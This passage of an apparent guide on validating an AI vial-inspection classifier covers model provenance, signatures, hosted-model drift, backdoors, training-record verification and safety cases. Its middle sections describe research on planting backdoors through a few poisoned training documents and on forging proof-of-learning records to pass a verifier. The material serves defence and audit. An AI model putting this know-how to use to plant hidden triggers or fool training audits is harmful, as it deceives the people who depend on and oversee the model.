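| GPU driver | The version number | A short training run with known hashes | Security notices, length of support | Most of the internal workings |
| Labelling contractor | Every label and its history | Images with known answers, mixed into the work | Personal logins, training, audits, limits on AI tools | How carefully each person looked |
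| Cloud hardware | The GPU type and driver version that the machine reports | The same short training run | GPU type, location, access controls, incident reports | Who had physical access, and faults that leave no trace |

Keeping the same GPU driver to make training repeatable conflicts with draft Annex 11, which would have the firm install security patches promptly. But the draft also says that firms should isolate unpatched systems from networks where relevant, so the vial firm could keep its training machine offline and bring in images by a controlled route. It could not do this with a rented GPU, whose driver the cloud provider may update at any time.

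### What bills of materials and model cards establish

A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the firm can search its bills to see which of its systems contain that library. Bills for AI also list models and datasets. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard that covers machine learning models. SPDX 3.0 is ISO draft standard 5962 (2026).

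A bill of materials can follow the SPDX format and still contain almost nothing about training. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require two entries for each AI package: the licence its makers declared and the licence the bill's author concluded applies. The format has a field for the training process, but SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* page describes it as free text, so "Trained on public photographs" would be a valid entry.

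Governments want more detail. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published seven groups of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. These are voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In July a wider group of agencies published minimum elements for all software, including AI. Under that guidance, organisations that buy software should request a bill of materials (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, 2026). None of this is part of GMP, but the vial firm can cite it as official guidance when a supplier asks why the firm wants a bill of materials.

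A *model card* is a publisher's description of its model. Cards typically cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training settings, datasets and performance, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, which documents the part of a CycloneDX bill that holds a card. A card can help a firm spot an unsuitable model early. For example, if the vial firm read that a network had learned only from images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, it would doubt that the network could help find hairline cracks.

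Both documents are the publisher's own account. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX record where a model came from but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. A publisher who forgot that one of its datasets contained mislabelled images would leave that out of the card, and nothing in the format would reveal the omission.

### What a signature establishes

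A signature links a file to whoever holds a particular secret key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that works as follows:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model, including parameters and configuration, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key.
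3. The user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If anyone has changed a single bit of the 100-megabyte parameter file, the check fails. But a successful check identifies the signer only if the vial firm knows whose key it used. The format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anyone can create. If the firm downloads the model and the public key from the same compromised website, an attacker could have replaced both. The firm should get the key from a different source and record whose key it is.

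NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, just before publication. The signed file therefore includes any fault that entered the model earlier. For Llama 3.1, one of the page's examples, the signature shows that NVIDIA released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not how Meta trained the model.

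Maruseac and colleagues hope to add training data sources and hardware details to the format. That would make it harder for a publisher to change its account later, but the details would still be the publisher's own claims, and proving how someone trained a model takes other methods.

For software libraries, the firm can ask for a signed record of how the package it installs was built from source code. SLSA, an industry specification now at version 1.2, grades these records. According to its *Build* page, Level 0 offers no guarantees, and Level 1 means only that a record exists, which is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, because the service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the people who run them.

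A Level 3 library very probably came from its official source code. If that code contains a rounding error, the library will too, so the firm still has to test the library. The firm would also have to test a model that its publisher trained on a Level 3 service, because the record could identify the data files but would not show whether their contents were sound.

### Test data the model may already have seen

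A firm cannot check that its test data are independent, as draft Annex 22 would require, if the model was originally trained on an undisclosed collection of text or images. Drapeau points out that the collection may contain the firm's test cases or nearly identical documents. A high score could then result from memorized answers rather than an ability to handle new cases.

The usual remedy is to test with data created after the model's release. This works well for the vial firm, which received the starting network on 3 August 2026 and logged the file's hash that day, so vials filled later cannot have been in the network's training data.

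The remedy works less well for a language model. Suppose the firm wants to test whether the model can pick out high-risk deviations. If the site writes 20 deviation reports a month and one in ten is high risk, collecting the 149 high-risk cases needed for a test that allows no misses would take more than six years. New reports may also copy whole paragraphs from old ones. If earlier versions of those paragraphs appeared in a published inspection report, the model may already have been trained on the important part of the "new" case.

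A hosted model's release date is uncertain because the provider may have retrained the model since. The firm also has to send its test cases to the provider to run the test. A contract can forbid the provider to train on them, but the firm has no practical way to confirm that the provider complies. The safest course is to use each set of cases once and write new ones for the next version of the model.

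The firm could also use confidential documents that never left it. These are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, whatever their date, and the firm probably has hundreds. But this is weaker evidence than a date, because it depends on no employee or contractor ever having pasted one into a public chatbot. That may be good enough for a non-critical use, where a qualified person checks every output, but for a critical use the firm would be claiming that the documents are independent of the training data when it cannot fully check this.

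### Hosted models that change without notice

A supplier can replace a model without changing anything the user sees. Scilife gives the example of a vision system that has inspected vials reliably for a year when a routine supplier update replaces its validated detection model with a different one but leaves the screens unchanged. If the system is on the firm's own premises, the firm can block remote updates, and its hash check at start-up will detect a replaced file. With a hosted model, the firm has no file to check, and according to Drapeau the provider can change the parameters, the standing instructions that accompany each request, the safety filters and the supporting infrastructure.

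*Version pinning* means asking for a specific named version instead of the latest one. It prevents an unexpected switch to a newer version, but the name may cover only the parameters, so the provider could alter the safety filters and keep the same version name. Providers also retire old versions. If the firm needs four months to test a replacement and the provider gives two months' notice, the firm will have to stop using the service or use an untested version.

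A notice clause requires the provider to announce changes. The contract should define "change" to include changes to instructions, filters and number formats, because otherwise the provider will decide which of these to report. A small drug maker may not have the bargaining power to get such a clause. If the provider breaks the clause, the firm may never find out, since according to Sharif no production service signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a specific model version.

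Testing with fixed reference inputs does not depend on the provider's honesty. The firm sends the same 300 inputs every night and compares the answers with the approved ones. This will quickly reveal a large change but can miss a small one. If an update alters one answer in 100, the chance that all 300 answers stay the same is about 5%. If it alters one in 1,000, the chance is about 74%. An update at nine in the morning affects a full day's work before the next test, so the firm should keep every input and output in case it has to recheck them.

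Ordinary rounding differences will change some answers even when the provider has changed nothing, so the firm first has to measure how many answers normally change. Suppose three or four of the 300 answers usually change overnight. If 40 change one night, the firm should stop using the service and ask the provider why. If six change, nobody can tell whether the model changed.

Together, these measures may be adequate for summarising old deviation reports if a qualified person checks the summaries. They would be a poor basis for releasing a batch, even if the final Annex 22 allowed it. The EMA asked the experts at its 2026 workshop how firms can track changes in cloud-based AI, which suggests that the drafters consider the problem unsolved. A firm that needs a stable language model would do better to download one and run it on its own computers, because it would then have a fixed file with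 a hash. The training data would still be unknown.

### Hidden behaviour that testing can miss

Someone who can add material to a model's training data may be able to plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of such an attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, which would make large models hard to attack.

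They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack was meant to plant a harmless behaviour: the models would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

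Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of planted examples remained about as effective. The fine-tuned models also did about as well on standard tests as models without planted examples, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed a difference.

The study covered only language models and a few simple behaviours, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to an image network. Further training on clean data weakened the planted behaviour in some experiments, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that companies normally do before release. The study still gives reason to doubt that a huge training collection makes a small amount of bad data harmless.

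This limits what the vial firm's test can show. Suppose the classifier had a backdoor that made it accept any vial with a small blue mark on the stopper. If 1% of defective vials had this mark, a test with 1,000 defective vials would include about ten marked ones, and the engineers would find them among the misses. But if no vial in normal production had the mark, the classifier would pass. The claim that it misses fewer than 2% of defective vials would still be true, because it concerns vials like those in the test. Testing more ordinary vials would not help, since none of them would have the mark.

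Researchers have developed scans that look for backdoors directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that spent several years on the problem. One type looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the user has other models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Another type works backwards to find an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's trials. Scans that worked for images often failed for text. Nobody has found a reliable way to remove a backdoor without harming the model, and even after a repair the user cannot be certain the model is clean.

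The vial firm's network is small by current standards, so a scan is worth trying. A positive result would be a good reason to choose another network, but a negative result would not prove that the network is clean.

A deliberate attack on the classifier seems unlikely. The attacker would have to plant a behaviour that survived fine-tuning for a purpose they didn't know, and then get marked vials onto the filling line. Anyone with that much access could do harm more easily. Accidental triggers are a more realistic worry. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If most of the cracked vials in the training images came from line 2, where a clamp shows at the edge of the picture, the classifier might treat the clamp as a sign of a crack and miss cracks on line 1.

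Draft Annex 22 has a control that could reveal this. During testing, the system would record which image features contributed to the verdict, for instance as a heat map, and experts would review whether those features are relevant. They would see the problem if the heat map highlighted the clamp, but they could not find a trigger that is absent from the test images this way.

The firm could also train a second classifier from random starting values, without the downloaded network, and reject any vial that either model rejects. A backdoor in the download would then not be enough to get a cracked vial accepted. If each model wrongly rejects 0.8% of good vials, the pair would wrongly reject between 0.8% and 1.6%. The second model would probably be less accurate because it would learn only from the firm's own images. It also would not protect against bad images in that collection.

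Those images could be a weak point if a contractor labels them. If 250 of the 200,000 had deliberately wrong labels, a random check of 1,000 would miss all of them about 29% of the time. Any it did find would look like honest mistakes. The firm's own inspectors should relabel every image that the contractor calls "good" but a trial model scores as probably defective, and a random sample of the rest. The firm should also compare error rates between individual labellers, which is possible only if the contract requires personal logins.

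### A supplier file for the downloaded network

The file below brings together what the vial firm knows about its starting network. The publisher and all the entries are invented.

| Subject | Evidence in the file | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 2.1, 25 million parameters; received 3 August 2026; hash a07c…19e5 | Nothing important |
| Publisher | Signature verified with a key from the publisher's own website | Whether anyone altered the model before the publisher signed it |
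| Agreement | A public licence that allows commercial use and excludes all warranties | Whether the publisher would announce a fault |
| Training data | The model card, which mentions "about 1.3 million public photographs" | Which photographs, who labelled them, and whether anyone tampered with them |
| Training process | The model card, which names the method and the number of passes | Seeds, hardware, software versions, and how many failed runs came first |
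| Performance | The publisher's accuracy figure for everyday photographs | How well the network suits vials, until the firm tests the finished classifier |
| Bill of materials | None; the firm asked on 5 August and received no reply | Which other models or datasets the publisher used |
| Hidden behaviour | One scan of the parameters, with no finding | Whether the scan missed something |
| Independence of test data | Filling records showing that the firm made all test vials after 3 August 2026 | Nothing important, if the records are correct |
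| Changes | The firm's own stored copy, which the publisher cannot alter | Whether later versions correct a fault in this one |

The firm cannot repeat the publisher's training because the seeds and hardware details are missing, but it does not need to. Possible hidden behaviour matters more, because a full test of the classifier cannot rule it out. The firm reduces that risk by controlling who can handle vials before inspection and by reviewing heat maps for both lines.

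M. Lind of the quality unit approves the file only as the starting point for training the vial classifier. A. Novak, the engineer, checks the publisher's page on the first working day of each month. If the publisher withdraws version 2.1 or reports a fault in it, Lind reopens the file and decides whether the classifier can stay in use.

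## Checking that a model came from the data and code claimed

Suppose the vial firm pays a contractor to fine-tune the classifier and receives a parameter file, 25 checkpoints and a log in which every hash is correct. The contractor could still have trained for three passes and billed for ten, added another client's images, or made up the log without training anything. An intact hash chain does not rule out any of this, because it only protects entries from later changes.

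The firm's test on fresh vials will measure the miss rate regardless of where the model came from. The model's origin matters for what this test cannot check, such as whether the model has a hidden behaviour that no test vial triggers, or whether 59 training runs in a row passed, as the contractor claims. GMP rules require records of training but not proof that the records are true, so the firm has to decide how thoroughly to check them.

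### Signatures and secure hardware

The easiest check is an attestation, in which the contractor signs a statement listing the hashes of the images, code and final parameters. Like the signature on a downloaded model, it prevents the contractor from quietly changing the account later. It also gives the firm someone to hold responsible. But the contractor could sign a false statement, so the firm has to trust the contractor completely.

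Secure hardware shifts that trust to a chip manufacturer. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that when software starts inside it, the hardware measures what was loaded and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The firm can check the signature remotely before it sends any images. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the GPU and encrypt its link to the processor. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the firm can use the GPU's report to verify that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper chip in its protected mode.

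The measurement at launch covers the software but not the images the software reads later. The training program therefore has to hash the image list and the final parameters and add those hashes to the signed report. Intel's version has a field for data added while the program runs, as *PAL*M* (2026) describes.

With those hashes in the report, the firm knows that the approved program ran on genuine hardware and used the listed images. The firm does not have to repeat the training, so this method works even if training never gives the same parameters twice. The firm still has to review the program, because an image loader that silently skipped 788 damaged files would also get a valid signature.

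The contractor has to arrange the hardware before training, because this method cannot attest to a run that has already happened. On many older machines only the main processor offers the protection, and full-scale training on that processor is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). The paper's design keeps the model and the random numbers in the protected processor, sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes a random sample of them.

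### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The other methods check the calculation instead of the machine. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a trainer keep checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings as evidence of the work. This evidence was intended for settling disputes about who owns a model and for checking work done by outside computers. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the updates up to the next, and compares the result with the recorded parameters.

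Rounding usually makes the recomputed parameters differ slightly from the recorded ones, so the verifier accepts any difference below a set limit. To save time, the verifier can check only the largest updates in each pass, on the theory that forged records contain unusually large updates. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a history by working backwards from the finished parameters would take at least as much computing as training.

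*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by people who had worked on the original proposal, showed that a forger can do better than that. Both of the verifier's concessions are weak points. The limit leaves room for updates that never happened, and in one published attack it was loose enough to let the model differ by 10% after 100 updates. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest updates can also influence which updates are largest. The paper's forgeries passed under a range of settings with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better theory of how training behaves.

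The vial firm could avoid both problems. If training repeats bit for bit on matching machines, the limit can be zero. If the firm replays everything, or picks stretches at random after the contractor has handed over the record, the contractor cannot influence which stretches are checked. Even so, proof-of-learning aims only to make forgery take as much computation as training. It was not meant to stop a contractor who is willing to do a full training run on different data.

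### Testing what a model has memorised

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address that kind of contractor in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call their goal *proof-of-training-data*. The trainer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier applies three kinds of check.

The first sets the random seed from the training data. The trainer hashes every training example, joins the hashes with a number of the trainer's choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing one label would change both. This makes it hard for a trainer to invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

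The second check uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

*M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d*

If the average held-out loss is 0.12 and the loss on one training image is 0.07, the score is the difference, 0.05. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that image. If it doesn't jump for most of the images claimed for a stretch of training, the trainer probably didn't use them in that stretch. A verifier can run this test on 1% of the data, and the researchers estimate that all their new checks together take 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

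The third is to retrain suspicious stretches, as in proof-of-learning, and this costs more.

The researchers tested these checks on GPT-2, a small language model, with 18 checkpoints. The memorisation test detected a record that joined two different runs, another with fake checkpoints made by averaging, and small amounts of missing data. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier cannot test undisclosed examples. Retraining the stretch where data had been added did reveal the  additions. A trainer who added a modest amount of data in only a few stretches could still avoid detection, and Choi and colleagues say they cannot yet catch a planted backdoor.

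They tested the method only on language models and warn that image models, which see the same data many times, may need a different version. The vial classifier sees each image ten times, so its scores would be harder to interpret. The firm can still use a simpler form of the first check. It waits for the contractor to confirm the hash of the image list, then draws the seed itself.

### Cryptographic proofs

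A cryptographic proof gives much stronger assurance. The trainer produces a short mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct, and anyone can check the certificate quickly without repeating the calculation. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the data and parameters secret, which would suit a contractor who does not want to reveal them.

Buyers need to ask what such a proof covers, because two different kinds have similar names. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes between proofs that every update followed from the committed data and proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The second kind does not cover the training steps, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of the second kind, despite the phrase "proof of training" in its title. An accepted proof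 establishes the value of a measure, such as the loss, for a particular set of parameters. The vial firm could learn as much by testing the model on its own vials.

Proving every update takes far more computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is long, often involves randomness, and carries its state from each step to the next. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, and cites about 15 minutes to prove one training step. At that rate, the vial run's 25,000 updates would take about 260 days to prove. At 10,000 times the computation of a ten-hour run, they would take more than 11 years. Faster methods have appeared since, but the gap is so large that the firm can rule this option out for now.

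### Two contractors and a referee

Arun and colleagues propose a way to get a firm guarantee with less computation. A client gives the same job to two or more contractors and accepts the results if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client can be the referee.

Suppose contractors A and B both train the vial classifier from the same images, code and seed, and return different files. The firm settles the dispute in two phases. In the first, it looks for the update where they parted:

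1. Each contractor sends the hashes of its 25 checkpoints. They match up to update 13,000 and differ at 14,000.
2. Both contractors rerun those 1,000 updates and send a hash after every 40. The hashes match at 13,480 and differ at 13,520.
3. Both rerun those 40 updates and send a hash after each one. The first mismatch is at update 13,503.

Each contractor has rerun only 1,040 updates, which take about 25 minutes. An update is a fixed sequence of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. In the second phase, the contractors send a hash of the description, inputs and outputs of each operation in update 13,503, and the firm finds the first operation where the hashes differ.

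If the contractors describe different operations, the firm compares both with the agreed model. If the inputs differ, it traces them back to the last checkpoint or to an earlier operation, where the contractors still agreed. If only the outputs differ, the firm gets the inputs and runs that operation itself. The contractors cannot change their accounts between phases, because each checkpoint hash is built from the hashes of the operations that led to it.

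This works if at least one contractor is honest. If both return the same wrong file, there is no dispute, so the firm doesn't learn that the file is wrong. That could happen without collusion, for instance if both rent faulty machines from the same data centre.

The firm pays for at least two complete runs, and honest contractors must get identical bits even on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library for this called RepOps, which performs additions in the same order on all hardware. It increased the training time of a language model with about a billion parameters by 67% on a GPU with plenty of memory and by 374% on a smaller GPU.

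*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tries to spare the trainer that slowdown by letting an auditor reproduce the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units later on an ordinary processor. To work out how the units do this arithmetic, the researchers fed them carefully chosen numbers and looked at which small values survived. On Ampere chips, the unit adds eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight. On the later Hopper chips, it adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits, whereas ordinary arithmetic would round to the nearest value.

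The resulting simulators matched the hardware bit for bit in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices that the researchers tried. An auditor has to know which GPU the trainer used, and the simulation is slow. The researchers have not yet reproduced a whole model or convolutions, the main operations in many image classifiers. They also tested only 8-bit and 16-bit inputs, whereas the vial firm trains with 32-bit numbers. *Hawkeye* is therefore no use to the firm today, though it may eventually let auditors check runs whose trainers took no special precautions.

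### Open-1B

The most ambitious attempt so far to let outsiders check a training run is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Each hash covers the data, the parameters, the gradients and the rest of the training state. Computing the hash took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step.

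Anyone can replay a step on one machine, which may be an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The machine loads a checkpoint, rebuilds the same batches of text and does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. It adds their gradients in the order the cluster used, updates the parameters and compares the hash. The design should work for any number of devices, but Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper reports no replay on a different number.

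Even without the hashing, training was 5.2 times slower than standard PyTorch on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times slower on eight. With a hash at every step, it was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on 48 GPUs. Training on the 48 GPUs took nearly 28 days, but would have taken about four at PyTorch's measured speed.

The slowdown also limited how much text the company could train on. On a standard set of benchmarks, Open-1B averages 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens. Open-1B does better on two of the tests, but on one set of trivia questions it scores 30.0 to OLMo 2 1B's 50.1. The smaller number of training tokens may not explain the whole gap. To save time, Donaghy and colleagues did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit PyTorch run with the same recipe.

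### What a single hash can prove

A hash cannot by itself prove how a model was trained, although Donaghy and colleagues write that the one hash resulting from the whole run "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". Someone who invented all 80,957 steps could hash them just as easily. The hash commits the company to one account of the run, and the evidence comes from people who replay the steps and find that they match.

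Outsiders would have very good reason to believe that the published data and code produced these parameters if people they trusted had replayed every step, starting from the published seed. Each step that nobody has replayed is a place where someone could have altered the model. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take almost two and a half years at the published speeds, so the paper proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps. This requires someone to track which steps are unchecked and make sure the volunteers' reports are real.

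The volunteers also all use RepOps, which the paper describes as proprietary. A fault in RepOps would affect training and replay in the same way, so the hashes would still match.

Even a complete replay would not reveal harm hidden in the disclosed data. The training mix has 332 million documents from public collections, far more than anyone can read, and the poisoning experiments described earlier needed only 250 planted documents. If someone had planted that many in one of those collections, every replay would reproduce the backdoor and every hash would match. The paper concedes that an audit does not remove bias, but claims that it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because an auditor who knows which documents went in may still not know what the model learned from them.

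The narrower claim is better supported. A trainer who used secret data would have to produce a record that outsiders can test step by step, and those outsiders could detect with certainty any false step they happened to check.

### How many steps to check

The chance of checking a false step is simple to calculate. Suppose a run has *N* steps, the trainer altered *k* of them, and an auditor checks *s* steps at random. The chance of finding at least one altered step is close to

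*1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ*

If the trainer altered 10 of 100,000 steps and the auditor checks 1,000, the auditor checks 1% of the run:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096*

The auditor has about a 10% chance of catching the trainer. To raise it to 95%, the auditor has to check about 26% of all steps:

*1 − 0.74¹⁰ = 0.951*

If the trainer altered only one step, the auditor would have to check 95% of the steps. A single altered step could matter because a typical Open-1B step processes 4.7 million tokens, easily enough to hold 250 documents of average length. This does not establish whether a backdoor planted in one step would last until the end of training.

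These figures assume that the auditor can check any step without replaying earlier ones, which requires the complete training state from just before that step. For Open-1B, the parameters and running averages take up about 16 gigabytes, so saving them at every step would have filled 1,300 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps reduces this to about 13 terabytes, but an auditor who wants to check step 12,350 then has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 50 steps.

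In a run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, an auditor who checks 1,000 random steps has to compute about 37,000, because each replay starts from the preceding checkpoint. If the auditor compares the hash at every computed step, the chance of finding at least one of ten scattered alterations is about 99%, compared with 10% if only the 1,000 chosen steps are compared. It would be simpler to pick whole stretches between checkpoints at random. Replaying 26% of them gives a 95% chance of finding an alteration if the ten altered steps are in ten different stretches, but only a 26% chance if they are all in the same one.

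The trainer must not know in advance which steps will be audited. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the trainer seal the complete record before the auditor draws steps at random. In one test, they fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters for 100 updates, saved a checkpoint every five updates, and planted three false records. A separate program picked ten updates at random and found one of the false records after replaying 34 updates. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145, so even a partial audit can take a large share of the original training time.

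They also tried directing most of the checks to updates where the loss or the parameters changed unusually. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% or 67% when the fault was a learning rate four times too high, but increased it by 38% when the fault was skipped updates, which did not stand out. The researchers set the number of checks knowing which updates were false, which a real auditor would not know. The trainer also supplies the figures that guide the checks and could smooth them.

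### Comparing the methods for the vial run

| Method | What a passed check rules out | Whom the firm has to trust | Cost for the vial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Later changes to the contractor's account | The contractor | Almost nothing |
| Secure hardware | Unapproved software, and tampering by the machine's owner | The chip manufacturer, and whoever reviewed the program | A suitable GPU, arranged before training |
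| Proof-of-learning | Crude forgeries | Nobody, but the tolerance leaves room for cheating | Some hours of retraining |
| Proof-of-training-data | Invented checkpoints and missing data | Nobody, but the tests are unproven for image models | A few per cent of the run, plus any retraining |
| Cryptographic proof of every update | Any departure from the calculation as encoded | Whoever encoded the calculation | 260 days or more |
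| Two contractors and a referee | Any departure from the agreed run | At least one of the two contractors | Two slower runs, plus 25 minutes each in a dispute |
| Full replay by the firm | Any departure from the declared data, code and settings | The firm's own staff and machine | About ten hours on one GPU |

The last row is attractive only because the run is small. Open-1B's trainers need volunteers and sampling because nobody can afford to repeat a month's work by 48 GPUs. The vial run takes one GPU ten hours, so the firm can repeat it overnight. Replaying a sample of five of the 25 stretches between checkpoints would save only eight hours, and the firm would have only a 20% chance of catching a contractor who had altered one stretch.

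### A replay audit of the vial run

The main difficulty is getting two machines to agree. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 updates of larger models without a single wrong bit, but only on the same type of GPU with the same software. The vial firm should therefore write the GPU model, driver and container into the contract. It should also require the contractor to use deterministic mode. The audit then goes as follows:

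1. The firm sends the contractor the image list, the starting network and the container with the code. The contractor confirms their hashes in writing.
2. The firm draws the seed and sends it.
3. Both sides run the first 1,000 updates and compare hashes. If they differ, the engineers find out why before the real run.
4. The contractor trains the model and saves the full training state, not only the parameters, every 1,000 updates.
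5. The contractor sends all 25 sets of hashes, and the firm has them timestamped before it starts the replay.
6. S. Patel, who had no part in the training, replays the run from the first update and compares every set.
7. Patel replays one stretch again with a single label deliberately changed, and confirms that the hashes no longer match.

The last step tests the audit itself, because a bug might make the comparison program report a match for any input, and nobody would notice as long as the contractor was honest.

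If all 25 sets match, the firm knows that the declared images, code and settings produce exactly this file. It no longer has to trust the contractor's log on that point, because it has made the same model on its own machine. The contractor's work was still worth paying for, because the contractor chose the settings and wrote the code.

Suppose instead that the hashes match at update 13,000 and differ at 14,000. Patel first repeats those 1,000 updates on the firm's machine, in case the firm's GPU made an error. If the result is the same, the contractor repeats them too, and the two sides narrow the difference down to one update, as in *Verde*. If the contractor's GPU had a temporary fault, its hashes will now match the firm's, but a contractor who added images will have to explain why the declared ones give a different result.

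If the hashes never match, even in step 3, the firm cannot use this audit. It could rent the same machine as the contractor, ask for secure hardware, or train the model itself. It should not accept parameters that are "close enough", because that would bring back the tolerance that Fang and colleagues exploited.

Even a perfect match does not rule out several problems. The contractor might have trained 30 models and reported ten, and replaying the ten would not reveal the other 20. If the contractor had obtained the test images and used them to choose the learning rate, the replay would match just as well, so the firm has to keep those images away from the contractor. A replay also repeats any wrong labels and faults in the code, so someone still has to review the code.

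The replay also starts from the downloaded network, whose training the firm cannot repeat. The firm can show how its classifier developed from that file, but it has only the publisher's account of how the file was made.

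## Writing a safety case that claims no more than the evidence shows

The vial firm now has a test report, a training record, a supplier file and perhaps the result of a replay. Each supports a different claim, and people can easily cite one for a claim it doesn't support. A matching replay, for example, is not evidence that the classifier finds cracks. In a *safety case*, the firm writes down what it claims, which evidence supports each claim, and why.

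### The parts of a safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers now write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons.

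People who write safety cases often draw the argument as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each kind of part in the argument its own shape.

| Part | What it is | Example for the vials | Shape in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | "The classifier misses fewer than 2% of vials with critical defects" | Rectangle, called a goal |
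| Argument | The way smaller claims support a larger one | "We consider each filling line separately" | Parallelogram, called a strategy |
| Evidence | Something a reviewer can open and check | The test report | Circle, called a solution |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means | The list of critical defects | Box with rounded ends |
| Assumption | Something the firm relies on without supporting it | "Future vials will resemble the test vials" | Oval marked A |

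A solid-headed arrow runs from each claim to its support, and a hollow-headed arrow runs to its context. A hollow diamond under a claim means it has no support yet. The standard forbids loops, so a claim cannot end up supporting itself.

Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim probable but does not prove it. A classifier that does well on 1,000 test vials could still do badly on the next 1,000. The working group also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The vial firm could write the same argument as numbered sentences without losing anything important.

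### AMLAS and the FDA's credibility report

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues created at the University of York, adapts the safety case to machine learning. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, model verification and deployment. At each stage, the model's developers gather evidence and use it to fill in an argument template.

The vial firm would start from the hazard, a cracked vial reaching a patient, and work out how the model could contribute to it. It would then write testable requirements, which always cover performance and robustness. A robust model can cope with inputs somewhat different from its training data, such as images taken under a fading lamp. The firm would collect three separate datasets, two for development and one for verification. After training and verifying the model, the firm would test it again inside the complete inspection system.

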